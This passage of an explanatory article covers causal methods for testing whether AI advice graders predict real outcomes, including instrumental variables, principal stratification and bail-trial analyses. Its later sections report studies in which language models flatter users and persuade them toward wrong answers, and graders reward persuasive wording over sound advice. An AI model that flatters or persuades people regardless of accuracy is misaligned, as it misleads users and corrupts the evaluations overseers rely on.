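with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of people, and $\sigma$ measures how much their outcomes vary for reasons other than the treatment. Halving $p$ doubles the possible error.

A larger sample doesn't help if the exclusion restriction fails. Suppose a reminder increases action by 4.2 points but also reassures everyone slightly, which raises recovery by half a point independently of the recommended action. The ratio is then about 12 points too high. A developer with a weak instrument should therefore worry about side effects too small to matter in most other experiments.

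### Recommendations that people will follow

Ngo and colleagues ask how an adviser could make the instrument stronger. In their mathematical model, people arrive one at a time, and an adviser recommends for or against a treatment. Some people initially expect the treatment to help and others expect it to harm, and these groups may also have different outcomes without the treatment. At first the recommendation changes nobody's mind, so it can't be an instrument.

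The adviser first lets people choose for themselves and records what happens. Comparing their outcomes gives a biased estimate, because the people who chose the treatment may have been better off anyway. But the difference could be large enough to convince even a sceptic who allowed for this bias that the treatment works.

The adviser then recommends the treatment to everyone if the early results were that good. If they weren't, the adviser still recommends it to a few people chosen at random, to learn more. The sceptics know this policy but can't see the early results, so a sceptic who is advised to take the treatment can't tell whether the evidence was strong or they were picked at random. If random recommendations are rare enough, the sceptic does better on average by following the advice.

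Ngo and colleagues give a limit on how common random recommendations can be. If a sceptic expects the treatment to change the outcome by $\mu$, a negative number, and thinks there is a probability $q$ that the early results will be convincing, the share of people whom the adviser selects for random recommendations can be at most

$$\frac{q}{q - 4\mu}.$$

If $q$ is 0.2 and $\mu$ is −0.05, the limit is 50%. For a more sceptical person, with $\mu$ at −0.2, it falls to 20%.

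The random recommendations now change what sceptics do, so the adviser can use them as an instrument to estimate the treatment's effect. A second procedure uses the growing evidence to persuade more people. The adviser doesn't have to persuade everyone, because the instrumental-variable estimate requires only some compliers.

Ngo and colleagues tested the procedures only in simulations. Their model assumes that people understand the adviser's policy and correctly calculate what to do, which is unrealistic for most chatbot users. It also assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, so the effect on compliers applies to everyone. The procedures are also ethically problematic because the adviser persuades some people to take a treatment by hiding how little evidence there is for it. Random reminders about advice that already has reasonable support would be easier to justify.

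### Is the effect on compliers worth knowing?

The economist Angus Deaton argued in 2010 that when researchers rely on an instrument, it determines which people's effect they estimate, and that there may be no particular reason to be interested in the effect on those people. Imbens replied that a credible estimate for part of the population is better than none, and that researchers can state separately the assumptions needed to extend it to everyone else.

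The usefulness of an instrumental-variable estimate depends on the decision at hand, as one of Imbens and Angrist's examples shows. During the Vietnam War, the United States used a lottery based on men's dates of birth to decide whom to draft first. With the lottery as an instrument, researchers can estimate how military service affected the later earnings of men who served only because of their lottery number. The estimate is useful for deciding how to compensate those men, but researchers may learn little from it about volunteers or about what would happen if everyone had to serve.

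The compliers are the people whose behaviour the advice changes, so they are an obvious group to care about. But who the compliers are depends on how the adviser delivers the advice. Suppose the sleep programme adds 30 points for the 20 people who do it without a reminder, but only 12 for the 10 who need one. An experiment that randomises the advice alone gives a ratio of 30, and one that randomises the reminder gives 12. Both ratios are correct, but a grader that predicted one would seem wrong in the experiment that gave the other.

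IZA World of Labor's *Using instrumental variables to establish causality* warns that the estimates generally don't apply to the whole population, or even to everyone who takes the treatment. The people who take it include always-takers, and the instrument provides no information about how much they gain.

An analyst can weight compliers to represent everyone, as with followers, but this works only if compliers gain as much as other people with the same recorded characteristics. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) finds that all instrumental-variable methods have problems when unobserved confounders change the size of the effect, and recommends a sensitivity analysis whenever researchers use these methods.

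## Comparing advice among people who would follow either: principal stratification

The instrumental-variable estimates for advice A and advice B apply to different sets of compliers, so subtracting one from the other is misleading unless each action has the same effect on everyone. A fair test of a grader that scores A above B must compare A and B among the same people.

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposed a general way to define such a group. Researchers often want to adjust a comparison for something that happens after treatment begins, such as adherence, but the standard adjustments don't estimate causal effects. Sorting people by what they actually did is valid only if their behaviour was essentially random among people with the same treatment and recorded characteristics (Jiang, Yang and Ding, 2022), which is rarely true of adherence.

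Frangakis and Rubin sort people by what they would do under each treatment instead. Two pieces of advice give four groups, called principal strata. In the invented insomnia trial, they have these sizes per 100 people:

| | Would follow B | Would not follow B |
|---|---|---|
| Would follow A | 20 (both) | 0 (only A) |
| Would not follow A | 50 (only B) | 30 (neither) |

The coin toss can't change which stratum a person belongs to. Someone who would follow either piece of advice belongs to the same stratum whichever piece she receives. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on surrogates in medical trials, notes that strata therefore play the same role as characteristics recorded at the start. Within each stratum, chance decides who receives A and who receives B, so a comparison between the two groups is causal.

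Actual adherence depends on the coin toss. The 50 people who would follow only B count as followers if the toss gives them B and as non-followers if it gives them A.

For the people who would follow both, the effect of receiving A instead of B is

$$E[Y(A) - Y(B) \mid D(A)=1,\ D(B)=1].$$

In the insomnia trial, 80% of this stratum recover with A and 60% with B, so A is ahead by 20 percentage points.

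### Why this group gives the cleanest test of content

B comes out one point ahead across the whole trial only because some people would follow B but not A. For them, the trial compares drinking less coffee with doing nothing. Only the people who would follow both A and B take the recommended action whichever advice they get, so only their results compare the two actions.

This comparison also avoids two problems with earlier methods. Advice A might worry people who ignore it, which would distort the instrumental-variable estimate, but those people are outside the stratum. A per-protocol estimate requires guessing how the sleep programme would affect the 80 people in 100 who never do it, but this comparison leaves them out.

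The result describes only the fifth of the trial who would follow either piece of advice. They may be unusually disciplined, and a demanding programme may suit them better than it would suit others. Any reassurance that followers get from A's wording also counts in A's favour, so the test isolates content only if both pieces of advice are about equally reassuring.

The stratum also depends on which two pieces of advice are compared. The people who would follow both A and B may not be the people who would follow both B and a third piece, C. So A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, each among the people who would follow both pieces of advice in that pair. No single list of scores could match all three results, even if the grader were perfect for each person.

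### How far the records identify the group

Nobody receives both pieces of advice at once, so nobody's records show both $D(A)$ and $D(B)$. Each group in the records can mix several strata:

| Recorded group | Who is in it | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| Received A and followed it | 20 who would follow both | 16 of 20 |
| Received A and ignored it | 50 who would follow only B, 30 who would follow neither | 26 of 80 |
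| Received B and followed it | 20 who would follow both, 50 who would follow only B | 37 of 70 |
| Received B and ignored it | 30 who would follow neither | 6 of 30 |

The analyst can fill in the middle column only by assuming monotonicity, which here means that anyone who would follow A would also follow B. This is reasonable if giving up an evening coffee is easier than keeping a strict sleep schedule. Everyone who follows A then belongs to the stratum that would follow both, and that stratum's recovery rate with A is 80%.

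This group's recovery rate with B is unknown. The log shows that 37 of the 70 people who followed B recovered, but not how many of those 37 were among the 20 who would also have followed A. All 20 may have recovered, along with 17 of the other 50, or none of the 20 may have, with all 37 recoveries among the other 50. The group's recovery rate with B could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the difference between A and B anywhere from −20 to +80 points. That range includes the true difference of 20 points, but the trial doesn't even show which advice is better for these people.

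A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range, because the range doesn't come from sampling error. It would be narrower if the two pieces of advice had similar adherence. Suppose that 40 people in 100 follow A, of whom 32 recover, and 45 in 100 follow B, of whom 27 recover. Under monotonicity, 40 of the 45 who follow B would also have followed A. Between 22 and 27 of the recoveries with B are among those 40, because the other 5 people can account for at most 5. Among people who would follow either piece of advice, the recovery rate is therefore between 55% and 67.5% with B and 80% with A, so A is ahead by between 12.5 and 25 percentage points.

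In general, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of people who follow each piece of advice, with $p_A$ the smaller, and let $r_B$ be the share who follow B and recover. In the stratum that would follow both, the recovery rate with B lies between

$$\frac{\max(0,\ r_B - (p_B - p_A))}{p_A} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\min(p_A,\ r_B)}{p_A}.$$

Unless the range reaches 0% or 100%, its width is $(p_B - p_A)/p_A$, the number of people who would follow only B divided by the number who would follow both. That is 5/40, or 12.5 points, in the second example. In the first, the formula gives 50/20, or 250 points, which is wider than the whole scale. The bounds are tighter when adherence to the two replies is similar, because the mixture then contains fewer people who would follow only B, and the analyst has to guess fewer outcomes. A developer testing a grader could therefore choose pairs of replies that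 are about equally easy to follow.

But monotonicity is also hardest to defend for those pairs. If A is much more demanding than B, few people will do A and refuse B. If they are about equally demanding, some people will prefer one and some the other, so adherence rates could be similar even though the followers are quite different. Suppose 5 of the 40 people who follow A would have refused B. The stratum that would follow both shrinks to 35 people, and A's lead could be anything from 0 to about 43 points. With no limit on how many of A's followers would have refused B, the stratum could be empty.

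### Narrowing the range

Recorded characteristics can help, because the analyst can calculate bounds separately for each kind of person and then combine them. Suppose that a log of the insomnia trial records whether each person's insomnia was mild or severe at the start. For every 1,000 people given each piece of advice, it shows:

| Insomnia | Follow A | Follow B | Follow B and recover |
|---|---|---|---|
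| Mild | 120 | 220 | 154 (70%) |
| Severe | 80 | 480 | 216 (45%) |

Of the 220 people with mild insomnia who follow B, 100 would not have followed A. They can account for at most 100 of the group's 154 recoveries, so at least 54 of the 120 who would follow both must have recovered. The records for severe insomnia don't rule anything out. Combining the two groups raises the lowest possible recovery rate with B from 0% to 27%, which narrows the range for the difference to between −20 and +53 points.

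Data from the group that received no advice can narrow the range further if advice has no effect on people who ignore it. The 20 people in 100 who follow A would also follow B, and the instrumental-variable calculation for A put their recovery rate without advice at 50%. For the 50 who would follow only B, the rate is 40%. Of every 100 people, 26 ignore A and recover but only 6 ignore B and recover, so the other 20 recoveries are among those 50.

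The analyst might then assume that cutting down on caffeine doesn't lower the average recovery rate in either stratum. Then at least 10 of the 20 people who would follow both must recover with B, as must at least 20 of the 50 who would follow only B. That leaves at most 17 of the 37 recoveries for the people who would follow both. Their recovery rate with B is therefore between 50% and 85%, and their rate with A minus their rate with B is between −5 and +30 points. B could still be slightly better, but the assumption rules out the most extreme possibilities, and many people would accept it.

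### Principal scores

To get a single number instead of a range, analysts often use principal scores. A principal score is the probability that someone with certain recorded characteristics belongs to a particular stratum. Under monotonicity, the score for following both is the share of people with those characteristics who follow A when given it.

The analyst uses the scores to pick out, on average, the people among B's followers who would also have followed A:

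1. For each kind of person, the analyst divides the share who follow A by the share who follow B. In the log above, this gives 120/220 (55%) for people with mild insomnia and 80/480 (17%) for people with severe insomnia.
2. Each person who followed B gets that fraction as a weight.
3. The weighted recovery rate estimates what B does for people who would follow both. The 154 recoveries among people with mild insomnia count as 84, and the 216 among people with severe insomnia count as 36. That makes 120 recoveries among 200 weighted people, or 60%.

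Subtracting this from 80% gives the correct difference of 20 points. The calculation relies on principal ignorability, the assumption that among people with the same recorded characteristics who follow B, those who would also have followed A recover as often as those who would not. The assumption holds in this log because severity explains the whole difference in recovery rates with B between the two strata.

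Without recorded characteristics, the method gives the wrong answer. Everyone who follows B gets the same weight, so the weighted recovery rate equals the unweighted one, 37 of 70 or 52.9%. The estimated difference is 27.1 points, the same as from comparing A's followers directly with B's. Principal ignorability is false here because 60% of the people who would follow both recover with B, but only 50% of the people who would follow only B do. Treating the two groups as alike understates B's recovery rate among people who would follow both by 7.1 points and overstates A's lead by the same amount.

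Predicting who would follow the advice isn't enough to fix this. Suppose a questionnaire classifies 40 of the 100 people as keen, including 16 of the 20 who would follow both and 20 of the 50 who would follow only B. If the recovery rates with B in each category are still 60% for people who would follow both and 50% for those who would follow only B, the estimate falls only from 27.1 to 26.2 points. A questionnaire that identified everyone's stratum would solve the problem, but an imperfect one has to record the reasons willing people recover more often.

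An analyst can't test principal ignorability directly, but data from the no-advice group can make it look implausible. In the insomnia trial without severity records, the earlier calculation showed that 50% of the people who would follow both recover unaided, compared with 40% of those who would follow only B. If both strata recovered at the same rate of 52.9% with B, cutting down on caffeine would have to add 2.9 points in the first and 12.9 in the second. Assuming that it adds 10 points in both is simpler and gives the right answer, but that assumption is untestable too.

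A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong principal ignorability would have to be to reverse the ranking. People who would follow both may recover more often with B than people who would follow only B. Each point of that difference reduces A's estimated lead of 27.1 points by about 0.7, so B would catch up only if the difference reached 38 points. An analyst could reasonably conclude that A's action is better for people who would follow both, even without knowing by how much.

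### Risk scores for judges

Two analyses of an American trial apply related methods to algorithmic advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studies the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses an arrested person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before trial. A formula then combines the scores with other considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases people who sign a promise to return.

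Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai and colleagues analysed preliminary data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 cases with it, so the average effect on decisions was close to zero. But a useful tool might make the judge stricter with dangerous people and more lenient with harmless ones, and those changes could cancel out in the average.

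To check for this, Imai and colleagues defined strata by how arrested people would behave, not by whether the judge would follow the advice. In the simplest version, a "safe" person would not offend whatever the judge decided, a "preventable" case would offend only if released, and a "risky" person would offend either way. A good tool should make the judge more likely to detain people in preventable cases and less likely to detain safe people.

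Imai and colleagues' analysis requires four assumptions. The first two are that randomisation makes the groups comparable and that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. The second is plausible because people may not know whether the judge saw the PSA. The third is that a stricter decision never makes anyone more likely to offend, which Imai and colleagues acknowledge could fail if raising money for bail drove someone to crime. The fourth is that the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour.

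That last assumption is doubtful, since the judge also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Without it, the analyst can still tell in which direction the PSA moved decisions in each stratum, but not by how much. Making the assumption also lets the analyst estimate principal scores. For example, the chance that someone is a preventable case is the offending rate among similar people who were released, minus the rate among similar people who were detained. A negative result would show that an assumption had failed.

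For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of cases were safe, 13% were preventable with some amount of bail and 20% were risky. The PSA had little overall effect on decisions in any of these strata. It may have made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and, for violent crime, stricter with the more dangerous men. It appeared to widen the existing gap between how the judge treated men and women, but had no clear effect on racial differences in how the judge treated men. The results changed little when Imai and colleagues allowed for modest amounts of unrecorded information, but the estimates for women were very uncertain because only about a fifth of the people were women.

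Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the same data with fewer assumptions. They consider only what each person would do if given a signature bond, so they don't need to know what people would do under both decisions. A decision is wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends, or demands cash bail from someone who would not have offended.

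Nobody can see how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the randomisation, which should give both groups the same share of people who would not offend on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to a larger share of these people in one group, the judge must be demanding bail unnecessarily from a smaller share of them in that group.

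The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 |

Correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points. Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.1 points. Wrong decisions therefore fell by about 1.7 points in total, calculated from unrounded figures, although the records don't show how common wrong decisions were in either group. A change this small could easily be due to chance. In their fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes.

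The judge may have paid the PSA little attention. Decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in 75.5% when the judge could. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points, so most of the apparent adherence would have occurred without it. As in the Kenyan trial, the null result alone doesn't show whether the advice was at fault.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA had made every decision. The trial had no such group, so they calculated bounds. The bounds are tight when the judge and the PSA mostly agree, because fewer cases then have an unknown outcome. Similar adherence helps in the insomnia trial for much the same reason. The bounds show that the PSA alone would have demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did and, for violent crime, would also have made more wrong decisions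 overall. Following the PSA more closely would probably not have improved the judge's decisions.

This conclusion depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly preferable to the PSA only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Because the analysis counts only behaviour on a signature bond, it treats bail for a "risky" person as correct, even though it wouldn't stop them offending. Bail also isn't the same as detention, since some people pay it and go free.

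Researchers can also use the same data to test advice that nobody gave. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to decide each case from the information that goes into the PSA. Its decisions, too, would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge's. A developer could evaluate a newer model this way without showing its recommendations to anyone, if the trial recorded the information the model needs.

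Neither analysis compares two pieces of advice among people who would follow either, but they show two ways to handle not knowing which stratum each person belongs to. Researchers can estimate membership by making a strong assumption about the records, or choose a question that doesn't require knowing it.

### Pearl's objection

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, doubts that researchers who use principal strata are usually interested in the strata themselves. *Principal Stratification* (Pearl, 2011) distinguishes four uses. Strata can classify people by how they respond. They can help to approximate an answer about the whole population, as compliers do in some instrumental-variable studies. They can be what the researcher wants to learn about. Or they can limit the research, so that researchers study effects within strata because the framework permits nothing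 else.

He objects only to the last of these. Most authors, he writes, don't say whether they chose a stratum because it interested them, because it was mathematically convenient, or because they couldn't estimate anything else. He worries that the framework makes their results seem legitimate even though they give up on questions that matter for policy. He writes that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions." When asked for examples, he replied that every paper he had read on principal stratification seemed to have this problem except one, on hormone replacement therapy.

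Pearl's clearest example is the effect of a grandfather's income on a grandchild's education, other than through its effect on the father. Principal stratification can estimate this effect only for families in which the grandfather's income made no difference to the father. Most people who ask about the effect want to know about the other families too.

The insomnia trial raises a similar disagreement. Pearl would allow an analyst to ask how many people would recover if everyone did the sleep programme, including the 80 in 100 who refuse. Frangakis and Rubin avoid outcomes that depend on setting something the study doesn't control, and here the researcher controls the advice but not whether people follow it. Their caution is reasonable because the trial can't answer Pearl's question. But a developer working on an easier version of the programme needs that answer, and a result for the 20 who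 already follow the current one may be a poor substitute.

Dawid and Didelez (2012) go further than Pearl in *Imagine a Can Opener*, arguing that principal stratification is meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence, and may not be appropriate even then. In the insomnia trial, each person is assumed to have a fixed disposition to follow or ignore each piece of advice, but real people may not. Whether someone starts a sleep programme might depend on whether the message arrives before or after a bad night, in which case "would follow A" may be true of them on one evening and false on another.

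Others defended part of the approach. Joffe (2011), in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, thinks that people have taken its basic insights too far but considers them important, including its attention to how treatment effects vary with characteristics that nobody can observe before treatment. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, use examples from vaccine trials to argue that some effects within strata are of scientific interest, such as what a vaccine does to people who become infected anyway. They concede that another effect, which they use to evaluate immune responses as surrogates, is not of ultimate interest because it applies only to one trial, but they consider it useful for choosing which immune responses to measure in early trials of other vaccines.

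Testing a grader resembles that last case. The developer studies the 20 people who would follow either piece of advice because differences in content show up in their outcomes, even though they aren't the group the developer ultimately cares about. If a grader meant to judge actions ranks them wrongly even for these people, its scores need fixing. If it ranks them correctly, the developer has evidence about those 20 people and would have to argue separately that the same ranking holds for the rest.

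The defence is much weaker when the developer is deciding what advice to send. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* repeats a criticism by Stensrud and Dukes that nobody can observe the strata at the time of the decision. An adviser facing a new person with insomnia doesn't know whether she is one of the 20 who would do the sleep programme. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the stratum may be small or even empty, and that estimating its effect relies on assumptions that no experiment could disprove. As the bounds above show, without principal ignorability or a similar assumption, the insomnia trial can't show whether A or B is better for the group in which it was supposed to compare them.

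Strata can also change between a trial and ordinary use. Pearl points out that people who comply in a study may not comply elsewhere, where their incentives differ. A researcher who phones every week may persuade 40 people in 100 to do the sleep programme, while a chatbot that never follows up persuades only 20. Half of the people described by the trial's result would then ignore the same advice from the chatbot.

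## When a grader rewards persuasive wording

The wording of advice, like weekly phone calls, can persuade more people to do the sleep programme. A chatbot can sound certain, praise the user, write at length or mention details of the user's life. Any of these might make people more willing to act on its advice, whatever it recommends, and might also raise the grader's score. The score would then predict better outcomes even if the grader couldn't distinguish good actions from useless ones.

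In the invented insomnia trial, a grader that ranked two actions correctly looked bad because few people followed the better one. Persuasive wording can cause the opposite error, making a grader look good even though it can't tell which action is better.

### Separating judgement from persuasion

Suppose a developer chooses replies at random, so that scores are independent of how people would fare without advice. Under the exclusion restriction, and if nobody takes the recommended action unprompted, each reply changes the average outcome by $p\tau$, where $p$ is the chance that a person follows the reply and $\tau$ is the average gain among those who do. Testing the grader against outcomes then measures how the score $S$ varies with $p\tau$.

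Write each quantity as its average plus a deviation, so that $p = \bar p + \delta_p$ and $\tau = \bar\tau + \delta_\tau$. Then

$$p\tau = \bar p\,\bar\tau + \bar p\,\delta_\tau + \bar\tau\,\delta_p + \delta_p\delta_\tau.$$

The product of the averages is the same for every reply, so it doesn't vary with the score. The rest gives

$$\text{Cov}(S,p\tau) = \bar p\,\text{Cov}(S,\tau) + \bar\tau\,\text{Cov}(S,p) + E[\delta_S\,\delta_p\,\delta_\tau],$$

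where $\delta_S$ is the score's deviation from its own average.

The skill term, $\bar p\,\text{Cov}(S,\tau)$, is positive if the grader gives higher scores to better actions. The persuasion term, $\bar\tau\,\text{Cov}(S,p)$, is positive if people are more likely to follow highly scored advice and actions help on average. The persuasion term also rewards a grader for favouring easy actions, because the formula doesn't distinguish between reasons for following advice.

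Suppose an action raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, and 50% of people follow the advice to take it when the wording is plain, but 90% do when it is persuasive. The recovery rate then rises by 5 points with plain wording and 9 with persuasive wording. A grader that scores only style therefore looks valid, because the advice it scores higher produces almost twice the benefit. If the action instead lowered the chance of recovery by 10 points, the recovery rate would fall by 5 points with plain wording and 9 with persuasive wording, and the same grader would give the higher score to the more harmful advice.

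The table applies the formula to this example and two others. Each case has two equally common replies, one scored 8 and the other 4, which makes the three-way term zero. The units are arbitrary, so only the signs and relative sizes matter.

| Reply scored 8 | Reply scored 4 | Skill | Persuasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful action, persuasive wording | Same action, plain wording | 0 | +4 | +4 |
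| Harmful action, persuasive wording | Same action, plain wording | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Advice A (sleep programme) | Advice B (less caffeine) | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Action that adds 10 points, 90% follow | Action that adds 20 points, 40% follow | −6.5 | +7.5 | +1 |

In the bottom row, the grader ranks the actions in the wrong order and still passes the test, because advice to take the action it ranks higher produces a gain of 9 points, while advice to take the better action produces only 8. The developer would also miss the best option, persuasive advice to take the better action, which would produce 18 points.

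Most advice probably isn't harmful, so a grader that rewards persuasive wording can pass validation against outcomes. Suppose 80% of recommended actions add 10 points to recovery and 20% subtract 10, and half of each kind are worded persuasively. Suppose also that people follow 90% of persuasive advice and 50% of plain advice. The average action adds 6 points, so persuasive replies improve recovery by 5.4 points on average and plain replies by 3. The grader passes, although people who receive harmful advice lose an average of 9 points when the wording is persuasive and 5 when it is plain.

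The three-way term adds to a grader's total when the grader favours persuasive wording only where persuasion helps. Suppose half of all actions add 10 points and half subtract 10, so the average effect is zero and so is the persuasion term. If a grader gives 8 to persuasive advice to take a helpful action and 4 to all other advice, the total is 9, and the grader deserves credit for both the 7 that comes from skill and the 2 that comes from the three-way term.

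Persuasive wording can also change who follows the advice, which makes the skill term harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the advice harms people with an unrecorded condition. Those people might refuse the plain version but follow the persuasive one, which would halve the overall gain. A grader that scores the persuasive version higher would then have a negative skill term, even though both versions recommend the same action.

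### Experiments on presentation

This matters only if presentation changes what people do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants could check the model only by judging its arguments, which they did badly. The consistently right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%.

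In one of the experiments, conversations with the assistant were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer it recommended. This comparison comes close to varying the wording while holding the advice fixed, but a conversation adds arguments as well as style, so the experiment can't show how much the style contributed.

Language models were only modestly more persuasive when they were right. In the last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood. Participants started out about 90% confident in their own answers, so GPT-5 talked many of them out of firm beliefs.

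*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. A grader that rewards explanations may therefore be rewarding persuasion, while one that rewards sources may be rewarding a feature that helps people reject bad advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant adapted its explanations to how much each user trusted it, offering arguments for or against its own answer. Among the most trusting users, over-reliance was 42.4% with this adaptation and 56.4% without it.

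The evidence on confident wording is weaker, and neither of the following findings shows that it makes people act. In an experiment with 1,364 people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became more confident after seeing a model's answers along with its stated confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more sure of their decisions when an AI system displayed high certainty, but the style of its explanations had no detectable effect on how much they said they relied on it.

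The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the UK trial, where adherence rose slightly when GPT-4o could see people's personal details. Seeing those details probably changed the advice as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

### Flattery and misplaced trust

The evidence on flattery is only correlational. In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no link between following advice and their overall measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When they split the measure into its components, flattery and validation-seeking were each associated with more advice-following. They ran this analysis after the main one had found no link, so these associations could be due to chance. The average length of GPT-4o's messages made no difference.

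Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 3,563 conversations. Of the 14 features they looked for, including mathematical arguments and appeals to authority, flattery was the most consistently associated with success. After allowing for how the participant had begun, the odds of success were 2.49 times as high when the adviser's opening message contained flattery. An adviser who would otherwise succeed half the time would then succeed 71% of the time.

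Two studies point the same way, so chance is a less likely explanation. But nobody randomised the flattery, and models flattered people more when arguing for an answer the person already held. A model may also flatter someone who seems friendly and is about to agree. Looking only at opening messages reduces this problem, but an experiment that inserted flattery at random would be much more convincing.

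People can also trust medical advice that doctors consider poor. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public answers that doctors and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had given to medical questions. Four physicians had sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy.

| Source of the answer | Participants who judged it valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
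|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. Still, these ratings barely differ between accurate and inaccurate answers, so a grader that learned from them would probably also be poor at telling the two apart.

The study doesn't show that wording was responsible, because Shekar and colleagues didn't vary it and the three kinds of answer were similar in length, tone and readability. Participants also only imagined being the patient. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, adds that the doctors had volunteered their answers on an online forum and may not have done their best. The study did randomise the label on the answers, and telling people that a doctor had written them increased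 trust in GPT-3's accurate answers but not in its inaccurate ones.

People don't always act on advice they rate highly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person and some received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as far more convincing than the human advice, higher in quality and more sycophantic. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences that could be due to chance.

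One reason may be that the two kinds of adviser recommended much the same thing. When they named an amount, it averaged £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for people. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words, which apparently improved its ratings more than its influence. A grader trained on these ratings would have rewarded the chatbot's style, raising scores but not adherence, and a test against outcomes would have exposed the problem. Persuasive style can hide a bad grader from such a test only when it also makes people more likely to follow the advice.

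### When the outcome is a purchase

A study of a Chinese matchmaking platform shows how a test against outcomes can end up measuring persuasion. The platform charges parents 469 to 1,688 yuan for a service to help them find partners for their adult children. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* analyzed 60 conversations between parents and human salespeople, 25 of which had led to a purchase. A language model scored each conversation on seven qualities.

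| Quality | Rank correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.018 |
| Overall score | 0.272 |

Of the seven qualities tested, only needs and pacing had statistically significant correlations with purchases after correction for multiple testing. The overall score predicted purchases less well than either, apparently because it included qualities that had little to do with buying.

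But the salesperson recommends buying the service, so a purchase measures adherence, not an outcome for the buyer. The correlations describe how the score varies with $p$ and give no information about $\tau$. A rubric could predict purchases perfectly even if the service never found anyone a partner. Some purchases evidently went badly. The study drew its buyers from a larger set of successful conversations, and half of that set showed a loss of trust after the purchase, with 43% mentioning a refund.

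The study is also weak evidence that good conversation causes sales. Willing buyers answer questions readily and rarely refuse, which may make a salesperson's pacing seem good. The paper acknowledges this possibility. It controls for the length of the conversation but not for how interested the parent was at the start.

The researchers then gave pacing 40% of the total weight and memory none, which raised the correlation with purchase from 0.272 to 0.351. This makes sense for a company that wants to predict sales, but reweighting an advice grader in the same way would tune it towards persuasion. The revised rubric does separate good pacing from pressure to some extent, because it limits the score of a salesperson who continues after three refusals. However, it doesn't penalise claims that an offer is about to run out unless the salesperson also overrides a refusal, and the human salespeople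 routinely made such claims when discussing the price.

### Remedies and their limits

A developer can start by grading the recommended action without the reply's original wording. Another model rewrites each reply as a plain list of what to do, when, for how long and with what exceptions, and the grader scores the list. The difference between this score and the original reply's score shows how much the wording contributed. A grader that scored only style would give every list the same score.

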